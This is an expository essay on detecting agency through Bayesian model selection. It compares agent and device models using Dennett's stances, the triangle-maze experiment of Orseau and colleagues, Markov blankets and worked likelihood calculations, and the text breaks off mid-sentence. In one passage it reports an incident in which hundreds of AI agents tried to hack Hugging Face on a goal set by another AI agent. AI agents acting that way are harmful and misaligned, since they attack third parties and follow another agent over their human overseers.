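# Detecting other agents as a model-selection problem

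## What is compared when something is explained as an agent

Agent detection is the task of deciding from a thing's behaviour whether it pursues goals. People and animals are the usual examples of agents, rocks are the usual example of non-agents, and many machines fall somewhere in between. One approach is model selection, the statistical practice of choosing which of several descriptions best accounts for a body of data. The observer writes one description that mentions a goal and another that does not, then checks which predicts the behaviour better relative to its size.

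In a small computer experiment in *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) moved a triangle along paths they had chosen through a grid of cells with walls and four coloured balloons. On one path, the triangle heads straight for the magenta balloon. A mechanical explanation is that it keeps going when the cell ahead is empty and turns when there is a wall. The other explanation is that it is taking the shortest route to the magenta balloon. Both explanations fit, but the one with a goal is shorter to state. On another path, the same triangle runs in circles for 25 steps. The mechanical explanation is better here, because the reactions are easy to state and heading for a balloon doesn't explain the path.

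### Dennett's three stances

Most of the vocabulary for this choice comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would use the laws of nature to trace electrical energy through the machine's circuits, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, the player ignores the physics and relies on what the program's instructions are supposed to do. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring in this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. They need physics only if something, such as extreme cold, stops the clock from working as designed.

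When the program is too complicated even for that, we can still use the *intentional stance*. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes this as treating the thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicting that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Anyone who sees a mouse facing a cat at one hole and cheese at another can predict what it will do this way without having studied mice.

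The design and intentional stances make prediction easier than working from physics, but each adds an assumption. When we take the design stance, we assume that nothing is broken. When we take the intentional stance, we also assume that the design is good, so that the machine picks something close to the best move. A mistake in the program will then make the prediction wrong even when every part works. Dennett advised starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as the system's performance requires.

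In his 1981 essay, Dennett held that if attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts its behaviour reliably and "voluminously", the system is a believer in the fullest sense. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by tracking particles alone, and asked whether people would then be believers only from the viewpoint of less clever observers. Dennett replied that observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. The Martians could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order by telephone and still miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order. A human who overhears one side of a phone call about bringing the boss home to dinner can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian would need an enormous calculation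 to make the same prediction. Dennett later developed this contrast into a point about compression in "Real Patterns".

Some philosophers accept explanatory success as a test for agency but not as its definition. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats it as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a score for goal-directedness measures only the fit between a system and somebody's formal model of it, so it is not an objective measure of the system. This dispute matters less for choosing between models, because Dennett and List both treat predictive success as what should be measured. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on how the observer has specified goals and surroundings, and Orseau and colleagues concede this by calling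 their own probability subjective.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the stance as an increasingly useful way to predict AI agents, contrary to the old objection that any goal belongs to the human operator. It cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents set about hacking the site Hugging Face, with a goal that came from another AI agent, not a human. It adds that there are still no definitions of *goal* and *belief* precise enough to let an observer measure either one.

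### A stone, a thermostat and a Go program

Three cases show the range. Orseau and colleagues took them from Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007) and updated the last one.

Treating a falling stone as an agent clearly does not help explain its motion. A thrown stone follows a parabola, and a wish to reach the ground does not explain why it takes that curve rather than another. The observer needs Newton's laws to predict the curve, and once those are included, the wish adds nothing to the prediction.

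A thermostat can be described almost equally well as a mechanism or as an agent. The reaction "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long and predict the same switching. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) recounts a decades-long argument over whether such feedback devices are agents, and this near tie partly explains why neither side has won. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* helps show what the thermostat lacks. An animal seeks food in many ways, set off by many different sights and smells. These episodes share a goal, but no single chemical explanation covers all of them and nothing else. A simple thermostat has only one sensor and one switch, so the mechanism already covers everything that the goal would.

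AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is a clear case of something better described as an agent. Orseau and colleagues considered only its policy network, which takes in a board position and puts out a move without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the agent description is that it wants to win at Go. Since the agent description is better even for this purely reactive network, whether a system merely reacts does not decide which description is better.

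### Two explanations as two sets of probabilities

To compare the explanations by calculation, an observer has to express both in the same form. Suppose a system receives an input *x* and gives an output *y* at each step. A *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of these inputs and outputs. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for every situation or history. Both kinds of explanation produce a policy, but they derive it in different ways.

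A *device model* specifies the mapping from inputs to outputs directly. For the triangle, it is a table with an entry for each combination of what lies ahead and which way the triangle last moved. An *agent model* consists of a *utility function*, which scores outcomes by how far they meet a supposed goal, together with beliefs about the surroundings and a rule for choosing actions. A *planner* then works out the policy from these. In *Agents and Devices*, the planner finds the best moves towards a given balloon and takes one of them with probability 1 − ε, leaving a probability ε for mistakes. With four possible moves, a single best one and ε = 0.1, the best move gets probability 0.9 and each of the others about 0.033. Dennett's design stance has no separate place in this scheme. A rule such as "the clock rings at the time on the dial" is a device model because it includes no goal for the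 clock.

Once each model gives a probability for every move, multiplying the probabilities of the moves that the triangle actually made gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the data if that model is right. The *prior* is the weight the observer gave each explanation beforehand, and the *posterior* is the weight it deserves afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(agent | data) / P(device | data) = [P(data | agent) / P(data | device)] × [P(agent) / P(device)]

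The ratio in square brackets directly after the equals sign is the *Bayes factor*. It measures how strongly the data favour one class of models over the other, regardless of which class the observer thought more likely at the start.

Probabilities can also be read as lengths. Suppose a mouse at a junction turns right half the time, left a quarter of the time, and goes straight on or turns back an eighth of the time each. An observer who wants to record its choices in as few binary digits as possible can write 0 for right, 10 for left, 110 for straight on and 111 for back. Each code word has −log₂ *p* digits, where *p* is the probability of the move. In general, an event of probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits in the best code for that distribution. This length is often not a whole number, but encoding a long sequence in one go keeps the total loss from rounding to about a bit. The better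 a model predicts the choices, the shorter the record. Some authors use natural logarithms instead and measure length in *nats*, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

Suppose ten moves occurred, and the agent model gave each a probability of 0.8 while the device model gave each 0.4.

| Model | Probability of all ten moves | Length in bits | Length in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 | 3.22 | 2.23 |
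| Device | 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.000105 | 13.22 | 9.16 |

The agent model saves ten bits, which is equivalent to a Bayes factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in its favour.

Orseau and colleagues report scores of similar size for the triangle. Its direct path to the magenta balloon scores 18.16 nats under the device models and 11.31 under the agent models. The gap of 6.85 nats is 9.9 bits, a Bayes factor of about 940 for the agent. They gave the two explanations equal priors, so the posterior odds are also about 940 to 1. An observer who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 for an agent would end close to even odds on the same evidence. The circling path scores 18.01 nats for the device and 37.48 for the agent. Guessing each of the 25 moves at random from four options would score 34.66 nats, so the agent explanation does slightly worse on that path than random guessing.

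### Why a flexible model has to pay for its flexibility

It is easy to find a model that fits if the observer may choose it after seeing the data. Dennett illustrated this with the lectern in his lecture room, which could be said to believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. But the observer already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to match, so the intentional stance yields no new prediction. Astrology has a similar flexibility, since its forecasts are vague enough for almost any event to confirm them.

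Mechanical explanations can be fitted to the path after the fact in the same way. The triangle can face six kinds of cell, and its last move can be any of four, which gives 24 situations. There are 4²⁴, or roughly 10¹⁴, tables that assign one of four moves to each situation. As long as the triangle never makes two different moves in the same situation, at least one of these tables reproduces its whole path with probability 1, so the recorded moves take no extra bits to encode once the table is known. If the observer could pick that table without a penalty, no agent model could beat it, and the walk to the balloon would count as a mechanism along with everything else.

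So the observer must also count the bits needed to specify which model is in use. Picking one table out of 4²⁴ takes 48 bits, whereas picking one balloon out of four takes 2. In Bayesian terms, each table has a prior weight of 2⁻⁴⁸ and each balloon has one of 2⁻². In general, a model whose description is ℓ bits long has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. The observer compares models by adding the length of each model's description to the length of the data given that model.

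The full 48 bits is too large a penalty for a short path, because many tables differ only in situations the triangle never encountered. Bayes' rule requires averaging over all the tables, which pools the weight of those that agree on what happened and reduces the penalty to 2 bits for each distinct situation that came up. A penalty remains because the probabilities of all possible paths sum to one under any class of models, so a class that can fit every path can assign little probability to any of them.

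This rule can count for or against explaining something as an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI system that builds theories of the world without having goals of its own, uses the rule to argue that such a system would tend to reject theories containing hidden agendas. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024 and are also likely to make some of its predictions less accurate. The argument is sound when the goal is added to a mechanism that already predicts the data. With AlphaGo, the goal replaces a very long list of numbers, so the same rule favours the agent explanation.

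### Being an agent, having a particular goal, having a mind

Model comparison addresses whether an agent is present. What the agent wants is a separate matter, and so is whether it has a mind.

Much research in psychology and machine learning infers goals from actions, often by *inverse planning*, which runs a model of planning backwards with Bayes' rule. These methods usually assume that there is a planner. Given the circling triangle and four balloons, such a method will still divide all the probability among the balloons, because the probabilities have to sum to one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *which* goal a system is optimising from *to what extent* it can be seen as optimising one.

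A path can also be clearly an agent's while its goal is unclear. On one of the paths in *Agents and Devices*, the triangle changes its target partway. The path as a whole scores overwhelmingly as an agent's, yet for a long stretch the calculation does not determine which of several balloons the triangle is heading for. Identifying a goal requires strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists full observability, optimal pursuit of the goal, perfect generalisation to new surroundings and an observer free to design those surroundings, and describes them as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Even under these assumptions, how specific the goal is remains an open question. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and whether a tennis player wants to win or to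 win by a margin. A detector can leave much of this unsettled, because it needs to sum over the candidate goals but does not need to single one out.

Dennett wrote in 1971 that we treat chess computers as intentional systems whatever we think about their consciousness, and that his definition did not say they really have beliefs. Ten years later he claimed that being predictable as an intentional system is all there is to being a believer. One can use the earlier, more modest position without accepting the later one. McGregor and colleagues do roughly this when they study what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent and stay neutral on whether a "true" agent needs something more. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), distinguishes asking how a system can be interpreted as an agent from using evidence to tell agents and non-agents apart, which requires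 a well-defined class of each. The device models supply the class of non-agents, which descriptions in terms of goals and beliefs do not define.

Researchers have used four kinds of criterion to make the comparison. Bayesian odds compare how probable the whole class of agent models is, given the data, with how probable the whole class of device models is. Description length favors the explanation that gives the shorter complete account of model and data together, and with matching priors and codes it largely agrees with the odds. Predictive gain measures how much better than chance a supposed goal predicts the system's choices, without comparing it to a rival mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues use this criterion, and their score is graded. Response to intervention requires the observer to change something, for instance by moving the magenta balloon while leaving the cells around the triangle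 as they were. A triangle that heads for the balloon should then take a different path, while one that only reacts to the cell in front of it should carry on as before, even if the two had made the same moves until then.

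## Choosing the system, its boundary and the evidence

In the triangle experiment, Orseau and colleagues chose what counted as the system, its inputs and its outputs before they compared any models. Outside such experiments, observers have to make these choices themselves, and the choices can affect whether they select the agent model.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) contrasts two places to draw the system's boundary in a product built on a language model. If the system is the model alone, a prompt or tool result is another input, and only a change to the model's weights, such as from further training, makes it a different system. If the system is the whole deployed product, including its prompt template and tools, a new template also makes it a different system. An observer with records from before and after a template change can pool them if the system is the model alone, but has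 to allow for two systems if it is the whole product.

### Four choices behind a verdict of agency

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices of this kind. They start from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs to pursue that goal. A *reference frame* is a set of decisions about what counts as meeting each condition.

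Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick illustrates the choice of boundary. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of what acts and senses, or an object in the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could enclose its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers of the network, with everything earlier counted as part of the world. The best policy can depend on which boundary the observer picks.

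Whether an action originates in the system is also debatable. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball falls because of energy from the ball and its operator. Researchers can make this condition exact with a causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others. But the same situation can contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another.

It is too easy to attribute goals to a system, as with Dennett's lectern. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C fits the goal of setting it to 20 °C. A utility function that scores every outcome as zero is consistent with any behaviour, because no action is a mistake. Abel and colleagues conclude that the observer needs some further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and model comparison supplies one. If every outcome scores zero, the agent model favours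 no action over any other, so it predicts no better than guessing. The broken thermostat's supposed goal does predict its output, but so does the rule "always output 20", which is just as short.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A policy with a fixed mapping from situations to actions is adaptive if its output only has to change with its input, but not if the mapping itself has to change.

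The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work. Their four conditions also raise different problems for model selection, because an observer can use the scores to decide which goals are worth assuming but has to choose the boundary and the variables before there are any data to score.

### A thermostat with three boundaries

Suppose a designer supplies thermostats to four buildings. Each thermostat senses whether the room is colder or warmer than its setting, then closes or opens an electrical contact. Two buildings have a heater and two have a cooler. One heater and one cooler run when the contact is closed, and the others run when it is open. The designer builds each thermostat to suit its building, so that every room stays near the setting.

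A thermostat considered alone has two situations to deal with and two possible responses to each, which makes four possible tables, so specifying one takes 2 bits. Suppose the observer also considers four goals: keeping the room as warm as possible, as cold as possible, close to the setting, or far from it. Specifying a goal also takes 2 bits. If the observer knows what the contact does in that building, each goal leads to a different one of the four tables. The agent and device models therefore make the same predictions and take the same number of bits to specify, so no record of the thermostat's switching, however long, can favor one model over the other.

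If the boundary also includes the heater, the output is heat rather than the position of a contact. The tie remains, but the goal may change. If the heater's fuse blows, the thermostat alone still switches as if to keep the room at the set temperature, but the thermostat and heater together never produce heat, which fits the goal of keeping the room as cold as possible.

Finally, we can treat the designer and all four thermostats as one system, with the equipment and its wiring as additional inputs. There are now eight situations, so specifying a table takes 8 bits. Specifying the goal of staying close to the setting still takes 2 bits, and the planner can compute the right response in all eight situations.

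| Boundary | Device model | Agent model |
|---|---|---|
| Each thermostat alone | 4 × 2 = 8 bits | 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
| Each thermostat with its heater or cooler | 4 × 2 = 8 bits | 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
| Designer and thermostats together | 8 bits | 2 bits |

With the widest boundary, the agent model is favored by 6 bits, a factor of 64. This margin assumes that the device models are plain tables. The eight entries follow a pattern, so an observer who also allowed short formulas would find a smaller margin.

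Abel and colleagues leave open whether predictive power could be used to select the frame. In this example it can, because all three boundaries have to account for the same switching in the same four buildings. If the observer scored each system only on its own outputs, the best boundary would be one around something that never changes, because its outputs would be the easiest to predict. But the observer can't use predictive power to decide what to record. Without a record of which building had which equipment, the planner could not have derived four different rules from one goal.

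### Looking for boundaries in raw dynamics

In that example, the world came already divided into thermostats, rooms and a designer. Some researchers try to start further back, with a record of many small parts such as particles, and find the boundary from their statistics. Their usual tool is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that screens an inside from an outside. If *z* stands for the inside variables, *s* for the outside ones and *b* for the blanket, then

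p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b)

Once you know the blanket *b*, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a burglar alarm that either movement or a power surge can set off. If the alarm has gone off and you learn that there was no surge, movement becomes more likely. So the surge belongs to the blanket around movement, even though neither causes the other.

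Much of the interest in blankets as physical boundaries goes back to a 2013 simulation by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which particles move through a fluid and influence their neighbours. Friston listed which particles affected which at the end of the run, took the eight most densely connected as the inside, and traced their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the inside particles rather like a cell membrane. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) points out that the number eight was arbitrary. Bruineberg and colleagues, who examine the simulation in detail, add that Friston counted only electrochemical influences, although the particles also exerted Newtonian forces on each other.

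*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) leaves more of this to the data. Its algorithm labels every small part at every moment as inside, blanket or outside. The labels can change over time, but a part must join the blanket before it can move from inside to outside. A few summary variables describe each group, and the inside and outside variables can influence each other only through the blanket variables. The algorithm alternates between improving the labels and its model of the dynamics, with a Bayesian preference for simple descriptions of the whole system. This preference is essential because, as Beck and Ramstead acknowledge, every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment, so having one doesn't single anything out.

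In a simulation of a burning fuse, the algorithm labelled the flame as the object, even though the flame keeps moving on to new material. In a simulation of Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging balls, it usually labelled the swinging balls as the object. In its second most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. The algorithm was also tested on the Lorenz system, a set of chaotic equations, where the only thing to observe is a single moving point. It labelled the point "object" when it was near one of the two regions it circles and "environment" when it was near the other.

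None of these objects is a plausible agent. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) uses the same algorithm for product design, with the surface of a cup as the blanket, and notes that the algorithm finds blankets without any guidance about what they should mean or do. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* makes a similar objection with a rock, whose boundary is reasonably clear and usually lasts longer than a living thing's. One reader replied that people act to keep themselves intact and rocks don't. This difference is real, but it concerns what the system does, so the observer still has to establish it by comparing an agent model with a device model.

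Researchers also disagree about how common blankets are. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that nearly all systems have them as the number of dimensions grows, provided that the blanket is allowed to leak a little. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, argue that blankets are unusual in living systems, because constant two-way exchange with their surroundings creates dependencies everywhere. On the first view, having a blanket is no evidence of agency. On the second, looking for blankets will miss most living things, which are the clearest cases of agents.

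Blankets can also enclose the wrong things. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the hammer and the patient's own motor command can both activate the same spinal neurons. Bruineberg and colleagues show that this puts the hammer in the blanket around the motor command, and so makes it part of the patient's boundary. A more detailed model, which included the tendon and muscle between the hammer and the neurons, would give a different blanket. Movement causes another difficulty. *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that if a person might walk left or right depending on what they see, no fixed set of places and times contains all of the person and nothing else. The author partly withdrew this after a reader suggested using variables that travel with the person, such as skin temperature. Beck and Ramstead's changing labels are another way to avoid the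 problem. For agent detection, a blanket search can at most propose candidate systems, which the observer then has to score.

### Scoring every region instead of choosing one

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) considers every possible region instead of choosing a boundary. Preference utilitarianism is the ethical view that everyone's preferences should be satisfied as far as possible, and he wanted to define whose preferences those are in a world described only by its physics. His model world is a *cellular automaton*, a collection of cells that each hold one of a few states and update simultaneously at each step by a fixed rule.

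A region is any finite set of cells at one time step, and the contents of those cells form a *structure*. The data are therefore a snapshot of how something is built, not a record of what it did. For each structure, Oesterheld asks which utility function *u* it serves, where *u* assigns a number to the entire history of the world. Bayes' rule gives

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

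The prior, P(u), is higher for utility functions with shorter descriptions. P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser, wanting to maximise *u*, would have put this structure in those cells at that time. P(structure) is the sum of P(structure | u)P(u) over all utility functions, so that the posteriors add up to one.

Ten cells with two possible states each allow 1,024 structures. If the chooser picks evenly among the structures that serve *u* well, each of those has a probability of 1/4 when there are only four of them, but 1/512 when there are 512. Oesterheld uses this difference to deal with entropy, a measure of disorder. Disorder tends to increase whatever the cells contain, so many structures serve the goal of increasing it, and finding one of them is weak evidence for that goal. The simplicity prior deals with the opposite case, a utility function made to fit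 one particular structure.

Instead of device models, the method has a constant utility function, which rates all histories the same. Oesterheld hopes that structures with no real preferences will get high posteriors only for functions like this. But the constant function makes all 1,024 structures equally likely, so it explains regular patterns poorly. Suppose all ten cells are in the same state. Two structures best satisfy the goal of making the cells alike, so that goal gives each a probability of 1/2, which is 512 times the probability under the constant function. With 1,000 cells, the advantage is 2⁹⁹⁹, which far outweighs the penalty for describing the goal. The method would then attribute to a crystal the goal of having a regular structure, although a simple rule that neighbouring cells match would explain the pattern equally well. Oesterheld warned that trivial agents with trivial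 preferences might dominate his total. Including device models would remove at least this kind of trivial agent.

To get that total, he adds up the results for every region at every time step. No computer can do this exactly, because the sums are infinite and the simplicity prior is incomputable.

### A test of the mechanism

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence turns agency into a property of the observer's perspective. They don't trust behaviour alone either, since the best poker player can still lose with bad cards. They propose to look at how a system transforms its inputs, and distinguish three classes:

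- Class I systems react immediately and have no memory. Apart from noise, an observer could work out the input from the output.
- Class II systems have an internal state, so earlier inputs affect later responses, but the rule for responding is fixed.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own past activity.

In symbols, the simplest Class III system is

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + noise, with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

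where *I* is the input, *R* the response, *T* the current rule and *G* the procedure for updating it. Kagan and colleagues hold that a system must be in Class III to be an agent, though not every Class III system is one. They simulated a thermostat, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage or current) and a modified memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity. When they fed in a signal that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the thermostat's sensitivity stayed constant and the ordinary memristor's settled down, but the modified one's kept changing.

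This hierarchy is still frame-dependent. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between fully on and fully off, in Class II. Nobody can recover the exact temperature from an on/off signal, so even the simplest thermostat fails the test for Class I. The switch in their simulated thermostat follows an external clock and ignores the input, so the thermostat doesn't regulate anything. More generally, an observer can turn any Class III system into a Class II system by treating the changing rule *T* as part of the internal state and *G* as the fixed rule. Abel and colleagues made the same point about adaptivity.

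The condition is also too strict for deciding when an agent model is useful, though Kagan and colleagues may be right about some richer kind of agency. AlphaGo's policy network isn't in Class III because it doesn't change as it plays, yet the agent description was clearly better for it.

### What different evidence can show

After choosing the system and its boundary, the observer has to decide what evidence to collect. Orseau and colleagues scored single trajectories, and MacDermott and colleagues scored policies. The observer may also change the system's surroundings and see how it responds.

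Often the only evidence available is a trajectory, as with an animal seen once in the wild. A trajectory can strongly favour an agent model, as the triangle's walk to the magenta balloon did. But it covers only the situations that came up, which may not distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a heater comes on at six every morning, when the house is always cold. It could be responding to the cold or following a timer. Seeing what it does on a warm morning would help show which, because both explanations predict the same behaviour on cold ones. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) warns about this kind of mistake, in which an observer treats an outside schedule as an action and so takes it for a choice.

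The full policy also covers situations that never came up. For software, an observer can often get close to the full policy by supplying inputs of their choice. This would expose the timer, because it responds the same way at every temperature. It also keeps the observer from attributing to a system a goal that fits only its recorded behaviour. But even a complete policy can leave the two models tied. The single thermostat's full policy has only two entries, and each of the four possible policies fits one goal and one mechanism.

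To break a tie like this, the observer has to change what the actions lead to. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler wired the same way, the thermostat will still close its contact when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. A designer who knew about the replacement would reverse the rule. Oesterheld similarly suggests putting a very odd organism in different environments to see whether the same utility function increases in all of them.

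A system that fails to adapt to a change may still have a goal. Someone who flips a disconnected light switch, for example, still wants light but wrongly believes the switch works. A fair test must give the system a way to detect the change and enough time to respond.

The observer also has to check whether the response serves the supposed goal. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, prove that a controller facing unpredictable challenges that need different responses can succeed only if information passes from its sensor to its output, assuming there is no other route. But they construct controllers that pass on the same information with opposite results. A thermostat that heats a cold room and one that heats a warm room respond equally reliably to changes in temperature, but only the first keeps the room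 near its setting.

If the policy covers every possible history of inputs, it includes how the system would respond to any change it could detect, but not how the system would have turned out if its designer or training had faced different conditions. This is why some causal analyses of a thermostat include the process that created it.

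## Computing the odds of an agent against a device

Once an observer has recorded a system's inputs and outputs, Bayes' rule can be used to calculate a probability that the system is an agent. Orseau and colleagues wrote out the full calculation. They average the predictions of many device models, do the same for many agent models, and compare the two averages, giving each equal prior weight.

Let *x* stand for all the inputs in a trajectory and *y* for all the outputs. Each device model *d* gives the outputs a probability P(y | x, d) and has a prior weight w(d), and the weights of all the devices add up to one. The weighted average is known as a *mixture*:

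D = Σ w(d) × P(y | x, d), summed over all devices *d*

On the agent side, a planner turns each candidate utility function *u* into a policy, and the mixture runs over the candidates:

A = Σ w(u) × P(y | x, u), summed over all goals *u*

Both classes start with a prior of ½, so the priors cancel:

P(agent | x, y) = A / (A + D)

Averaging lowers the log probability of the data only slightly compared with using the best member alone, because the data's probability under a mixture is at least its probability under the best member times that member's weight. With four equally weighted balloons as possible goals, the reduction is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

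Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version that includes every computable device, with more weight on shorter programs, but their experiments use much smaller classes.

### The agent score

The calculation begins by solving the decision problem for each balloon. Reaching the balloon is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. On a known map, the value of a move is therefore

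V(move) = reward now + γ × value of the best move available next

The observer can work outwards from the balloon, filling in the value of all four moves in every cell. Because delay reduces the reward, the best moves are those that begin a shortest path. There may be more than one such move. For example, if the balloon is up and to the right in open space, up and right are equally good.

Next, the observer allows for the error rate ε. If *b* of the four moves are best in the current cell, each best move has probability (1 − ε)/b and each other move has probability ε/(4 − b). Reinforcement learning researchers call this an *ε-greedy* policy.

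Nobody knows ε in advance, so Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight. If *k* of the *T* moves on a path were best moves, the average is

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)ᵏ εᵀ⁻ᵏ dε = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* moves out of *T*. The probability of the whole path, given the goal, is this average times 1/b for every best move and 1/(4 − b) for every other move. For ten moves without a mistake, the average is 1/11. With one mistake it is 1/110, and with five it is 1/2,772.

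### The device score

A device's response depends only on its last move and the kind of cell ahead in that direction. Each combination of the two is a *context*. Devices can also behave randomly, so each context has its own four probabilities, one for each move, and the observer averages over all possible sets of four with equal weight. If a context came up *n* times and the four moves occurred n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, the result is

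3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

The device score is the product of these factors over all the contexts that came up.

A simpler method gets the same number one move at a time. The probability of a move is one more than the number of times it has already occurred in that context, divided by four more than the number of times the context has already come up. The first move in a new context has probability 1/4. If the triangle keeps making that move whenever the context returns, the move's probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7, as the observer in effect learns the device's table.

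### A ten-step path by hand

Suppose the triangle moves up five times and then right five times through an open grid with four balloons, and its last move takes it onto one of them.

For the balloon it reaches, all ten moves are best moves. During the first five, right would have been just as good as up, so each contributes a factor of 1/2. After that, the balloon is directly to the right and there is only one best move. With a prior of 1/4 for this balloon and 1/11 for the averaged error rate, the matching goal contributes

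1/4 × (1/2)⁵ × 1/11 = 1/1,408

The device score has four factors, if the start counts as a context of its own.

| Context | Moves made | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Start, no earlier move | up once | 1/4 |
| Last move up, empty cell ahead | up four times, right once | 1/280 |
| Last move right, empty cell ahead | right three times | 1/20 |
| Last move right, balloon ahead | right once | 1/4 |

Their product is 1/89,600. The matching goal alone therefore gives odds of 89,600/1,408, or about 64 to 1, that the triangle is an agent, a probability of 98.5%. The other three balloons can only raise that probability.

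If the triangle counts as facing up before it has moved, the first move belongs in the second row of the table. The device score then improves to 1/40,320, and the odds fall to about 29 to 1. The counts that Orseau and colleagues published for one of their own paths have no separate context for the start, so their program would probably give odds closer to 29 to 1. The way the start is recorded can therefore cut the odds from a ten-step path by more than half, though nobody would think of it as an assumption about agency.

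### Results for six paths

Orseau and colleagues scored six kinds of path through their maze. The scores are negative log likelihoods in nats, so lower is better.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Inefficient route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
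| Changing target partway | 64.49 | 30.30 (92.14 if the goal must stay fixed) |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Two of the printed results contain small errors. For the wall-following path, Orseau and colleagues report that the device leads by 17.24 nats, but the two scores differ by 25.46, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. Even the smaller lead corresponds to odds of about 30 million to 1, so the conclusion stands. For the circling path, they report a lead of 19.40 nats, but the scores give 19.47. The printed device score of 18.01 is probably a misprint, because a triangle that turned the same way at each of 25 steps in open space would score 18.08 as a device, which gives the printed lead.

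The inefficient route takes 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. Each move brings the triangle one step closer to the balloon, takes it one step farther away, or hits a wall and leaves it in place, so between 15 and 30 of the moves were mistakes. The odds still favour an agent by 11.49 nats, compared with 6.85 for the perfect walk to the magenta balloon. A long path with a weak tendency towards a goal can provide more evidence of an agent than a short path with a strong one, so the posterior is a poor measure of how efficiently a system pursues its goal.

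Wall-following is more debatable because, as Orseau and colleagues admit, one might be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls". Their agent class had no such goal, so the score of 45.55 applies only to seeking balloons. Adding the goal would not necessarily change the result, because the device's rule determines which way the triangle turns, which a wish to avoid walls leaves open.

### Letting the goal change

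On the fifth path, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon and then turns towards the green one. If the agent model allows only one goal, much of this path looks like a series of mistakes, and the log odds favour the device by 27.66 nats. Allowing the goal to change shifts the log odds to favour the agent by 34.18 nats.

Orseau and colleagues took the idea from research by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum on how people infer intentions, and the method from *Context Tree Switching* (2011), a paper on data compression. After each move, the observer updates the weight of every goal by Bayes' rule, then takes a small share of the total and redistributes it equally among the goals:

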